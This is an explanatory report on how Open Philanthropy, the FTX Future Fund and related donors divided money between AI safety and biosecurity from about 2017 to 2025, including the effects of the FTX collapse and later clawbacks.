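Open Philanthropy also paid for some of the centre's exercises, in which former officials and other leaders act out their response to an invented disaster. In October 2019 the centre held one called Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In its scenario, a new coronavirus spreads from animals to people and kills 65 million in 18 months. COVID-19 appeared in China within weeks. The exercise had covered many of the difficulties that followed, such as disputes over travel and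 false information online, but there is little sign that governments changed their plans in the time they had.

Smaller grants supported training. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records $127,600 for the centre in June 2018 and $42,000 for SynBioBeta, which runs conferences on synthetic biology. The money paid for a biosecurity fellowship and a panel at SynBioBeta's 2018 conference, which would bring together many of the people who might one day have to worry about misuse of the technology. The entry's headline attributes the whole sum, about $170,000, to Johns Hopkins, although a quarter went to SynBioBeta.

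### Sherlock Biosciences, 2019

Sherlock Biosciences received about $18 million in 2019, not counting a separate investment. The company uses CRISPR, a set of molecular tools best known for editing genes, to recognise genetic sequences. Researchers design a guide molecule that matches part of a virus's genome. When the guide binds to its match, an enzyme starts cutting other molecules nearby, which releases a signal. Adapting the test to a new virus mostly means designing a new guide, which takes far less time than developing a conventional test from scratch.

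A test for any human virus, the company's larger aim, would help with ordinary infections and with an engineered pandemic, where early detection could matter a great deal.

In May 2020 American regulators granted emergency authorisation to Sherlock's COVID-19 test, the first CRISPR-based test to receive it. Specialised laboratories could run the test in about an hour. It detected only one known virus, and it came months after the disease had spread around the world. Sherlock's progress supports the idea that donors can fund useful technology before a crisis, but the universal test remained a longer-term aim.

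### The change of biosecurity staff

After a long search for a specialist, Open Philanthropy hired Jaime Yassif, who led its biosecurity programme from 2016 and by her own account recommended about $40 million in grants. Longterm Wiki lists her as the investigator of the June 2018 grants. Later that year she moved to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats and receives money from Open Philanthropy. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, later took over the programme.

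Open Philanthropy made no biosecurity grant in 2018 on the scale of the one to the Johns Hopkins centre. The departure of the programme's only specialist may have slowed its grantmaking. However, the centre's first grant covered three years, so it did not need another in 2018 regardless of who ran the programme, and the renewal came in 2019, about when one would expect it. Sherlock's grant came from the science staff, who had not changed. The dates therefore do not show whether the vacancy or the ordinary cycle of renewals explains the gap.

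The staffing did affect who made the decisions. Biosecurity depended on its programme officer, while Karnofsky was closely involved in AI himself.

### The grants of 2021

COVID-19 killed millions of people and drew more attention to pandemics than any grant could have. Open Philanthropy's awards from the pandemic's second year are only modest evidence either that it responded by sharply increasing biosecurity funding or that it came to expect governments to take over.

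Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists 20 consecutive awards from March and April 2021, of which these ten concern AI or biosecurity:

| Recipient and purpose | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI fellowship, 2021 class | AI | $1,300,000 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy training | AI | $291,214 |
| University of Cambridge, machine learning research | AI | $250,000 |
| Hypermind, AI forecasting | AI | $147,180 |
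| Machine learning conference, workshop on security and safety | AI | $3,000 |
| MIT Media Lab, Kevin Esvelt's research | Biosecurity | $1,000,000 |
| Stanford University, lipid nanoparticles | Science and biosecurity | $610,000 |
| Center for a New American Security, lessons from COVID-19 | Biosecurity | $250,000 |
| UC Davis, COVID-19 antiviral studies | Science and biosecurity | $100,642 |
| Tampere University, global catastrophic risks | Biosecurity | $5,656 |

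AI received $1.99 million and biosecurity $1.97 million. Without the two grants labelled as both science and biosecurity, biosecurity's total falls to $1.26 million and AI leads by 1.6 to 1. Twenty awards are a small sample, and the August grant to CSET would have dominated the totals. Still, biosecurity funding did not surge in these weeks, a year into the pandemic. One malaria charity in the same list received $21.9 million, more than five times the ten AI and biosecurity grants combined.

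Only the UC Davis grant was clearly meant to address COVID-19. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, received its grant to study the strategic lessons of COVID-19, which would mainly be useful in a future pandemic. Lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty capsules that carry drugs or genetic material into cells, were used in two of the main COVID-19 vaccines but could also deliver treatments for many other diseases. Esvelt's group at MIT works on ways to prevent and detect engineered pandemics, and he later co-founded SecureBio.

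Two awards from December 2021 also funded work beyond COVID-19. Open Philanthropy gave NTI $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, which the site marks as having failed its source check. NTI was to press governments to give biological risks more priority, argue against the development of biological weapons, and work on methods to detect and contain catastrophic outbreaks. The grant followed earlier support in May 2020. The other award, of $540,285, supported individuals working or studying in biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy. Such grants increase the number of specialists but take years to have much effect.

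These two biosecurity awards and the five from the spring total $3.76 million. The UC Davis study received less than 3 per cent of that, and the study and the work on lessons from COVID-19 together received 9 per cent. The seven are not all of the year's awards, but they are consistent with a programme that kept to its purpose. By the standard Zabel had set out in 2017, COVID-19 was a warning of something worse. A donor of this size could also add little to the trillions of dollars governments were spending on the emergency, whereas few others would pay to prepare for a worse event.

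For 2021, Open Philanthropy likewise expected to "continue grantmaking" in biosecurity, AI and four other areas and to support GiveWell's top charities, for a combined total of more than $200 million. It ended up recommending more than $400 million. Global health was the main beneficiary of this growth. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy's announced support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million to $300 million, an increase as large as the gap between the plan and the result, so the extra money does not show a turn towards pandemics.

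### Guarding Against Pandemics

The Bankman-Fried family was the most visible new donor to respond to COVID-19. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a Washington advocacy group financed largely by his brother Sam, the founder of FTX. The group was active in 2021, before the Future Fund opened.

The group wanted Congress to spend $30 billion on preventing future pandemics, roughly what the Biden administration had proposed in the spring of 2021. The money would have paid for faster vaccine development, better tests, stocks of protective equipment and early warning of new diseases. The potential return was attractive for a donor, since a $10 million campaign that raised the chance of winning the $30 billion by one percentage point would bring in an expected $300 million of public money, or 30 times its cost. But nobody could measure how much a campaign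 changed that chance, if at all.

Congress did not approve the $30 billion. Negotiators cut the sum heavily as they shrank President Biden's main spending bill, which then stalled in the Senate in December 2021. Public attention had not produced lasting funding even while people were still dying of COVID-19. This weakens the view that the pandemic had made private money for prevention unnecessary.

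The family's spending is hard to compare with Open Philanthropy's. Guarding Against Pandemics was set up to lobby, which American law restricts for ordinary charities, and it also had a political committee that supported candidates. *The Washington Post* reported in November 2022 that the brothers' network had spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention since October 2021, but that figure combines research grants, including some from the Future Fund, with campaign donations. Very little of this spending would appear in a database of charitable grants for 2021. Still, one of the world's richest young donors had chosen pandemics as his first big political cause some months before he opened a fund that would also pay for AI safety.

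## The FTX Future Fund gives more to biosecurity than to AI, 2022

Four months after it opened, the Future Fund reported that it had committed $30 million to biological risk and recovery from catastrophe and $20 million to AI. This is the only clear case of a large longtermist fund reporting more money for biosecurity than for AI. The difference came from a few large awards, the biggest of which was an investment in a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

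### The launch

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and as much as $1 billion if it found enough good projects. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, and three of his business associates also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. His colleagues included William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement.

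The Fund's areas of interest included AI, catastrophic biological risk, effective altruism, better institutions, economic growth and relations between great powers. When a reader asked how economic growth compared with AI or biosecurity, the staff replied that they had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as those two. They added that the list was in no particular order and that they disagreed among themselves about priorities. Their main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving away money on a large scale, so the split by June was mostly a by-product of those tests.

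When Beckstead launched a prize contest that September, he said the Fund considered AI the development most likely to change humanity's course this century. It thought AI that could do scientific research might push economic growth well above 10 per cent a year and help end poverty and disease. But people might lose control of AI systems that sought power for undesirable ends, or whoever led in the technology might gain enormous power and misuse it.

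In biosecurity, the Fund tended to start with things someone could build. In March it ran a competition for project ideas, offering $5,000 or more for each one it chose to publish. Its model entry was an early detection centre. COVID-19 had spread widely before anyone noticed it, so earlier detection would give people more time to respond. Most existing systems also looked only for known pathogens, whereas a better one would detect new ones.

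### The June accounts

*Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, which took the Fund past its minimum for the year in four months. Effective altruism was the largest category, at $34 million. Biosecurity received 23 per cent of the money across 30 awards, while AI received 15 per cent across 76.

The Fund gave out money through three channels. More than 100 regrantors, outsiders with budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, could recommend grants, as could more than 50 other people who had no budget. The Fund's staff checked these proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. A three-week open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the staff funded 69. The staff also gave $73 million, more than half of the total, in 25 awards to projects they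 had found themselves.

The table uses the totals that the Future Fund reported for each channel. The fund rounded them to the nearest million dollars, so the channels add up to slightly more than the overall figures and the averages are approximate.

| Channel | AI awards | AI total | AI average | Biosecurity awards | Biosecurity total | Biosecurity average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 60 | $11 million | $183,000 | 11 | $1 million | $91,000 |
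| Open call | 15 | $5 million | $333,000 | 16 | $12 million | $750,000 |
| Staff-led | 1 | $5 million | $5 million | 3 | $18 million | $6 million |
| All | 76 | $20 million | $263,000 | 30 | $30 million | $1 million |

Outside regrantors strongly favoured AI. Nearly half of their AI money was a single $5 million award to Ought, a non-profit using language models to build a research assistant called Elicit. Their other AI awards averaged about $100,000, much the same as their biosecurity awards, but they found far fewer biosecurity projects to support.

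One likely reason is that a small grant can pay for a complete piece of AI research. The regrantors made more than 20 awards of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. A student with a computer can do some of that work, while a vaccine trial needs a laboratory and much more money. The regrantors' backgrounds probably mattered too, but the Fund kept their names private, so outsiders could not check this.

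The regrantors' preference for AI is only weak evidence that they disagreed with the staff. The staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantors. Much of the difference between the regrants and the staff's grants may come from which projects each group happened to know about.

Local knowledge also led to at least one biosecurity grant. A regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The Fund approved $175,000 within a day, and Leach chose the work over a pending offer from a law firm. His grant was about a sixth of the regrantors' total giving to biosecurity.

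In the open call, AI and biosecurity received almost the same number of awards, but biosecurity received more than twice as much money. The staff had hoped their published lists of ideas would attract projects they might not otherwise have considered. This worked as expected in biosecurity and less well elsewhere. Applicants proposed better protective equipment, ways to sterilise air or surfaces, and research to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The staff picked out only one comparable AI application, from Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University. He received $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

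Across the regrants and the open call, the Future Fund gave about $16 million to AI and about $13 million to biosecurity. Including the staff-led awards, three for biosecurity and one for AI, biosecurity received $10 million more than AI overall.

### The largest biosecurity awards

HelixNano, a biotechnology start-up, received $10 million to test a vaccine meant to work against all variants of the COVID-19 virus. The money was for preclinical studies, done before any tests on people, and a Phase 1 trial, which mainly checks safety in a small group of volunteers.

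Such a vaccine could save many lives, but COVID-19 was much less severe than the pandemics that longtermist funders most want to prevent. A vaccine for its variants also would not protect against an unrelated engineered virus. The stronger argument for the investment is that the company might learn to design broad vaccines for other diseases.

The next largest awards that the Fund made public by late July were also mostly for technology:

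| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AVECRIS | $3.6 million | A DNA-based vaccine system suited to production in many places |
| Sherlock Biosciences | $2 million | CRISPR tests, including paper ones that need no electricity |
| Khalil Lab, Boston University | $1.55 million | A cheap way to produce antibodies against new diseases quickly |
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | Staff to work on DNA synthesis screening, early warning and protective equipment |
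| Piezo Therapeutics | $1 million | Delivery of mRNA vaccines without lipid nanoparticles |

Open Philanthropy's biggest biosecurity grants had gone to the Johns Hopkins centre, whereas the Future Fund put more of its money into companies. Its awards to HelixNano, AVECRIS, Sherlock and Piezo were all investments.

HelixNano received $10 million of the $18 million in staff-led biosecurity awards. The other two recipients, unnamed in the June accounts, shared about $8 million, so at least one received about $4 million or more. That is more than any other biosecurity award the Fund had made public by late July. Its public lists then totaled roughly $91 million, so at least $40 million of the money in the June accounts was missing from them.

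### How firm the lead was

Without the largest award on each side, HelixNano in biosecurity and Ought in AI, biosecurity still leads, with about $20 million to AI's $15 million. If only HelixNano is removed, the two causes are level.

Including "recovery from catastrophe" in the biosecurity heading seems to make little difference to the comparison with AI. The phrase could cover food supplies after a nuclear war or shelters for survivors, neither of which has much to do with pandemics, but the public lists contain very little recovery work. The clearest example is $32,000 for an architecture student interested in building shelters. The Fund's public awards for vaccines, tests, antibodies, protective equipment and biosecurity policy came to about $22 million by late July. If nearly all of these were in the June total, biosecurity received slightly more than AI even when everything else under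 the heading is counted as recovery.

The Fund's spending on effective altruism is a bigger problem, because some of it served AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism received about $14 million for conferences, student groups and online resources. Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million, partly to run LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk at length. Biosecurity's $10 million lead would disappear if AI's share of the $34 million spent on effective altruism exceeded biosecurity's by about 29 percentage points. A split of 40 per cent for AI, 10 per cent for biosecurity and 50 per cent for everything else would be enough. That is quite plausible, but the actual division cannot be measured from the accounts.

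Investments affect the comparison even more. The totals given earlier for Open Philanthropy exclude them, while the Future Fund counted grants and investments together. Without HelixNano, biosecurity falls to $20 million. AVECRIS, Sherlock, Piezo and a $200,000 investment in protective equipment come to another $6.8 million. If the June total included all of these, biosecurity's grants were worth only about $13 million, compared with $20 million for AI. The AI figure would fall to $15 million if its one staff-led award, whose recipient is also unnamed in the accounts, was an investment too.

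The Future Fund's investments came out of the same budget as its grants and served the same purpose, so it makes sense to include them when asking what its staff chose to support. With investments included, biosecurity received more than AI. The lower figure, which excludes them, is fairer for a comparison with Open Philanthropy's grants, and it shows no biosecurity lead.

Counting investments across all of Bankman-Fried's businesses puts AI well ahead of biosecurity. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, puts the money that FTX gave or promised to AI organisations at more than $530 million. Of that, $500 million was a business investment in Anthropic, made from outside the Future Fund.

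### Awards after June

At the time of the June accounts, the Future Fund expected to award about another $25 million soon. According to Fortune (2022), it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, up $28 million from the June total.

The June accounts already included the $5 million for Ought among the regrants, so it was not part of that increase. Adding it to the $20 million for AI would count it twice. It is also separate from the staff-led AI award of $5 million.

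To catch up with biosecurity by September, AI would have needed $10 million more of the new money than biosecurity received. If all $28 million had gone to the two causes, AI would have needed at least $19 million, leaving at most $9 million for biosecurity. Some of the money probably went to neither, because the Fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, and that award was not on the Fund's public lists in late July. If the new money had been divided in the same way as the first $132 million, biosecurity would have gained about $6 million and AI about $4 million.

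But AI probably received more than that. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. If that figure was compiled in the same way as the June accounts, AI had caught up with biosecurity's June total, and biosecurity led only by what it had received since. Biosecurity's lead is clear only in June, though it may well have stayed slightly ahead until the Fund closed in November.

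### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022 the Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for improving or overturning its assumptions about AI. Beckstead thought the answers might change how the Fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He considered it quite possible that the work on AI was a "misguided sideshow", that AI deserved even more attention, or that the Fund was concentrating on the wrong parts of the problem.

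The contest concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Beckstead asked entrants to imagine that, for any job a person could do, a computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AI that changed the world as profoundly as that would count as AGI, even if people still did some jobs better. He gave three probabilities, which he described as odds at which he would be willing to bet either way, and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of them far enough:

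| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Change needed to win $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% |

The prize for either of the top two claims rose to $1.5 million if an entry moved the estimate below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. Beckstead also offered $200,000 for a new standard work on any of the three questions, or for the best critique of the Fund's position. At least six entrants would receive a prize even if none of them changed Beckstead's mind.

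He put the chance of AGI at 20 per cent by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100, so his figure for 2070 had to lie between the two. Multiplying that range by 15 per cent gives a 3 to 9 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and lead to such a catastrophe. The contest did not cover pandemics, so it could have raised or lowered the Fund's interest in AI without testing whether biosecurity was a better use of the money.

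Entrants also had reason to doubt the judges, because the Fund would decide the main prizes itself. Beckstead acknowledged that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might be reluctant to admit a mistake. He arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting near-term events, to review some entries. If the panel thought the Fund had wrongly withheld one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

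FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest was due to close on 23 December. Beckstead, who had already resigned, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, partly to encourage people who had started work on entries for the Future Fund to publish them. Entries had to address the likelihood of AGI by 2043 or the risk of losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070, and work posted since the original contest opened was eligible. Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and divided $225,000 among six winners. The top prize was $50,000, compared with the Future Fund's maximum of $1.5 million.

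## What the FTX collapse did to each field, 2022–2023

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff announced their resignations the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the Fund would probably not honour many of the grants it had promised.

After the collapse, grantees risked losing money they were still waiting for and having to repay money they had already spent. Open Philanthropy, the obvious place to turn for help, stopped making most new commitments within days. Both AI safety and biosecurity suffered, but the surviving records are too incomplete to show which lost more.

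### The unpaid grants

The Future Fund never published a list of its payments. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, and in October the FTX Foundation said that $90 million of its giving had gone through the Fund. If all of that $90 million had reached recipients, about $70 million of the awards remained unpaid, plus anything the Fund promised after 1 September.

An estimate that circulated online in November put the unpaid sum at $90 million of the $190 million promised. That total added $30 million for regrants to the $160 million, which almost certainly included them already, as the June accounts had. Without the double counting, the estimate falls to $60 million. The foundation's own figure is also doubtful, because it almost matches the total of the Fund's public grant lists in late July, about $91 million, and so may be a total of announced awards rather than payments. A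 range of $60 million to $70 million is a reasonable but uncertain guess for the unpaid sum.

In June, biosecurity had 23 per cent of the Fund's money and AI had 15 per cent. If the unpaid $70 million was split in the same proportions, biosecurity was short by about $16 million and AI by about $10.5 million. This assumes that the Fund paid both fields equally fast, which is doubtful. A third of the biosecurity money was the HelixNano investment. If the company had already received all of it, the two fields had equal shares of the rest, and each was short by about $11.5 million.

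Multi-year grants are often paid in instalments, so their recipients probably had more money at risk. The Fund had awarded $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, for three years of work on immigration and AI policy, and much of that could still have been unpaid when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Many other AI grants covered a summer or a few months of research, and those recipients had probably received their money. The Fund's biosecurity entries seldom include the length of the grant.

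University projects had more than $13 million in announced grants, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and at least 20 researchers at leading universities had more than $100,000 each. One doctoral student left Cambridge when his grant fell through.

### Clawbacks

The managers of a bankrupt company must collect as much as they can for its creditors, who in FTX's case included customers unable to withdraw their deposits. American law lets the managers undo some payments the company made before it failed. If a payment in the 90 days before the bankruptcy gave one creditor more than its fair share, they can try to recover the difference. They can also try to recover gifts the company made while insolvent, usually going back at least two years, because the gifts left less for creditors and brought nothing in return. This applies even if the recipient knew of no fraud.

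The Future Fund paid all its grants within the two years before FTX's bankruptcy, so the estate could try to recover them. If a charity had received $1 million and spent $800,000 on salaries, the estate could still demand the full $1 million, and the charity would have to ask new donors for money to repay it. FTX warned recipients that giving the money to another charity would not protect them, because the estate could pursue either charity.

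In 2024 an independent examiner reported that FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them. Molly, who wrote about the case alongside Open Philanthropy's lawyers, noted that the estate had started with the largest donations and did not expect the smallest to be worth pursuing. Yet she knew of many grantees who had received demands over grants of less than $50,000. The $70 million covers all causes, and there are no separate figures for AI or biosecurity.

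One of the biggest lawsuits concerned life-science funding that had little to do with catastrophic pandemics. CoinDesk reported in *FTX Seeks to Recover $71M From Its Philanthropic and Life Science Arms* (2023) that FTX tried in July 2023 to recover about $71.5 million that the FTX Foundation and a related charity, Latona, had put into life-science companies. According to a personal blog post, *TOGETHER Files 2 extra*, $53.25 million of this went to the company behind TOGETHER, a trial of existing drugs as COVID-19 treatments. Counting the $71.5 million as a loss to biosecurity would make that field look much harder hit than AI safety, mostly because of money given for another purpose.

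The lawsuit showed that the estate was willing to challenge investments as well as gifts. That mattered more in biosecurity, where the Future Fund had bought shares in several companies. A company that issued shares has a better defence than a charity, because it gave something in return, but it could still have to pay for a court case.

In September 2023, Stanford University agreed to return more than $5.5 million in FTX donations. A spokesperson told Blockworks that the gifts had been largely for pandemic prevention and research (*Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*).

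In AI safety, FTX asked the court in October 2023 for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. FTX had paid the center at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September 2022, and the estate said the center had rejected its requests, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The subpoena would have required the center to hand over information, which estates often seek before demanding repayment.

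Effective Ventures, the British charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay all $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, as Batycka reported in *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried's fraud revelation*. A spokesperson said that its projects could now raise money without donations going toward the settlement. Effective Ventures supported work on several causes, so the sum can't be assigned to either field. If the examiner's $70 million includes this settlement, it accounts for more than a third of the total.

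### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

Open Philanthropy's pause on new grants applied equally to AI and biosecurity, and also covered work to build the effective altruism community. The organisation still honoured its existing commitments, and staff could approve urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet a higher standard. None of the funds it directed had exposure to FTX.

Karnofsky expected the funding bar to rise partly because former Future Fund grantees would now apply to Open Philanthropy, giving it more projects to choose from. Open Philanthropy's available capital had also shrunk as share prices fell, notably Meta's. Even without these shocks, both the number of people working on long-term risks and Open Philanthropy's spending were growing.

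An invented example shows the effect of each shock. Suppose a funder has $100 million, receives good applications for $150 million, and ranks them by how much each dollar would achieve. It can fund two-thirds of the amount requested. If another donor collapses and its grantees apply for a further $50 million, the funder can cover only half. If its own budget then falls to $80 million, it can cover 40 per cent. Some applicants it would originally have funded now miss out, although their projects are as good as before.

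Karnofsky did not estimate how much each shock contributed. He cautioned that Meta shares were a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth than some people assumed, and that public estimates left out money already in their foundations. Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's 2023 review puts the fall in assets at 50 per cent, followed by a recovery. The summary is imprecise, since it describes annual giving as nearly doubling to over $750 million in 2023, but Berger had already reported more than $650 million for 2022 in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

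Open Philanthropy ended the pause about a month before announcing the end on 30 January 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, together with some made by FTX-linked funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, to allow for diminishing returns. Each team's head ranked that team's grants, and Karnofsky combined the lists, mostly deferring to the team heads.

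The staff also calculated how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend. With a 5 per cent annual investment return, spending about 8 per cent of the initial capital each year would use it up in 20 years, while spending 5.5 per cent would make it last about 50. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would receive 30 to 50 per cent of Open Philanthropy's available money, compared with about 30 per cent until then. Under the new bar, longtermist spending could roughly double before it reached the rate that would exhaust the money in 20 years.

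About 40 per cent of the previous 18 months' longtermist spending would have passed the new funding bar outright, and another 30 per cent would have passed on conditions such as needing little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have passed was 55 per cent, but he expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise because so many good projects now had no other donor. Many existing grantees faced a worse outlook than their field as a whole.

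Combining the lists also meant that a strong AI project that had lost its FTX money could displace a weaker biosecurity grant, or the other way round. Karnofsky published only the combined percentages, so nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell which field had more grants below the line.

Some readers of Karnofsky's November announcement thought Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so. They argued that the projects that had lost FTX funding still had the same people and ideas, so extra money might do an unusual amount of good. Others doubted that every FTX-funded project deserved rescue, and suggested about three months of funding to help people move on.

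In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the FTX collapse. They could ask it to replace FTX money that had never arrived, or money they wanted to set aside for FTX's creditors. Staff planned to apply their usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. They did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader pointed out that insurance can encourage a lawsuit because the plaintiff knows someone can pay.

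Donors with at least $100,000 to give could contribute to the effort or ask Open Philanthropy to forward them particular kinds of applications. Nonlinear, a non-profit that had received Future Fund money, used money from other sources to offer grantees with smaller emergencies less than $10,000 each.

In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy listed the programme for grantees affected by the FTX collapse under effective altruism community growth. Open Philanthropy's totals for AI and biosecurity may therefore leave out some of the help each field received. Five months after the programme opened, a reader asked how many grants it had made and how much they were worth, but got no answer in the discussion.

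### Grantees after the collapse

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, had spent little of its FTX grant and had other supporters ready to replace the money, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. ARC set the grant aside and by 2024 had returned it to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative costs. Open Philanthropy, which had supported ARC in March 2022, later gave it another $1.25 million over two years.

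The Center for AI Safety also kept working, despite its dispute with the estate. In May 2023 it published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which many AI researchers and executives signed. Longterm Wiki's summary lists support for the statement among Open Philanthropy's contributions to AI safety that year.

Lightcone Infrastructure had more trouble settling with FTX's bankruptcy estate. By its own account, it had received about $4 million from FTX and, by the time of the collapse, had spent nearly all of it on shared offices, LessWrong and a forum for AI alignment research. It offered the estate a large part of its assets and cash, more than it had left from the grants. The estate refused without making a counter-offer.

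The best-documented loss in biosecurity was a grant to the news organization ProPublica. The Bankman-Fried family's foundation, rather than the Future Fund, had promised it $5 million over three years for reporting on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, according to ProPublica (2022). ProPublica had received $1.6 million, and the remaining $3.4 million never came. Fortune reported that ProPublica's leaders had promised staff to continue the work with other resources. In December 2022 ProPublica said it would return the $1.6 million, and it reached an agreement with the FTX estate in November 2023.

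SecureBio, which the Future Fund had supported, also survived. Open Philanthropy gave it $4 million two years after the collapse, which suggests that SecureBio found a lasting donor but does not show that anyone quickly replaced the FTX money.

Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, had a $470,000 award to create some in health security. Early in 2023 someone involved with the organisation, speaking personally, replied to Karnofsky's account of the new funding bar. They said it was much harder to judge what Open Philanthropy would fund in biosecurity than what donors would fund in global health, which made the team more hesitant to start organisations that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff for funding.

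These organisations all survived the collapse, which is partly why records exist of what happened to them. A project that a student gave up, or a charity that nobody started, would leave far fewer records.

### Whether biosecurity lost more

Whether biosecurity or AI safety lost more depends on whether the Future Fund's investments are counted. With investments included, the fund's June totals suggest that biosecurity did. The fund had committed $30 million to biosecurity in four months, while Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants averaged roughly $26 million a year over the decade to March 2026. The Future Fund's AI total was only about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's yearly average for 2015 to 2021. Without investments, the biosecurity total could be as low as half of Open Philanthropy's yearly average, and AI looks more dependent on the Future Fund.

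Past awards are also an imperfect measure of the loss, because the Fund had already paid many of them. Both fields lost whatever it would have given in later years. Nobody can know how it would have divided that money, though its giving may already have been shifting towards AI by the autumn.

A more persuasive argument is that fewer donors were ready to replace the Fund in biosecurity than in AI safety. An AI researcher could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well as Open Philanthropy, and ARC had other donors ready to support it. Biosecurity had fewer specialist donors, and Charity Entrepreneurship's hesitation suggests how much depended on Open Philanthropy's decisions. An ordinary charitable funder also could not easily take over funding Guarding Against Pandemics' lobbying. However, vaccine and diagnostics companies could look for commercial investors,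 and pandemic researchers could apply to government health agencies.

Biosecurity grantees probably had fewer other funders to approach, but the evidence is too limited to show that their field lost more money or more projects than AI safety did. Later funding totals are a poor measure of those losses because ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and drew new attention and money to AI. A better comparison would require a list of unpaid grants by recipient and a record of which affected projects Open Philanthropy went on to fund, neither of which is public.

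## AI grants grow faster than biosecurity grants, 2023–2025

In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 5.6 to 1. In 2025 it committed $351 million and $65 million, or 5.4 to 1, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Funding for both slightly more than doubled in 2025, so AI had gained most of its proportional lead earlier, between the end of 2021 and 2024.

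### The totals for 2022 to 2025

Coefficient Giving's annual figures start in 2024. The 2022 entries are minimums because they use the partial counts given earlier, which cover one AI grant from March and a reader's total for biosecurity in the first part of the year. The amounts for technical AI safety are included in the AI total and come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). All amounts are in millions of dollars.

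| Year | AI | Of which technical AI safety | Biosecurity | AI to biosecurity | Technical AI safety to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 13 | Unknown | At least 14.4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | 168 | 46 | 30 | 5.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2025 | 351 | 157 | 65 | 5.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

Open Philanthropy had awarded $191 million for biosecurity by 17 February 2024, according to a reader's comment on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a survey whose author worked under contract to Open Philanthropy. That averages about $24 million a year from 2016, compared with about $31 million a year for AI from 2015 to 2021. In 2024, AI grants totalled more than five times their earlier average, while biosecurity grants totalled about a quarter more than theirs.

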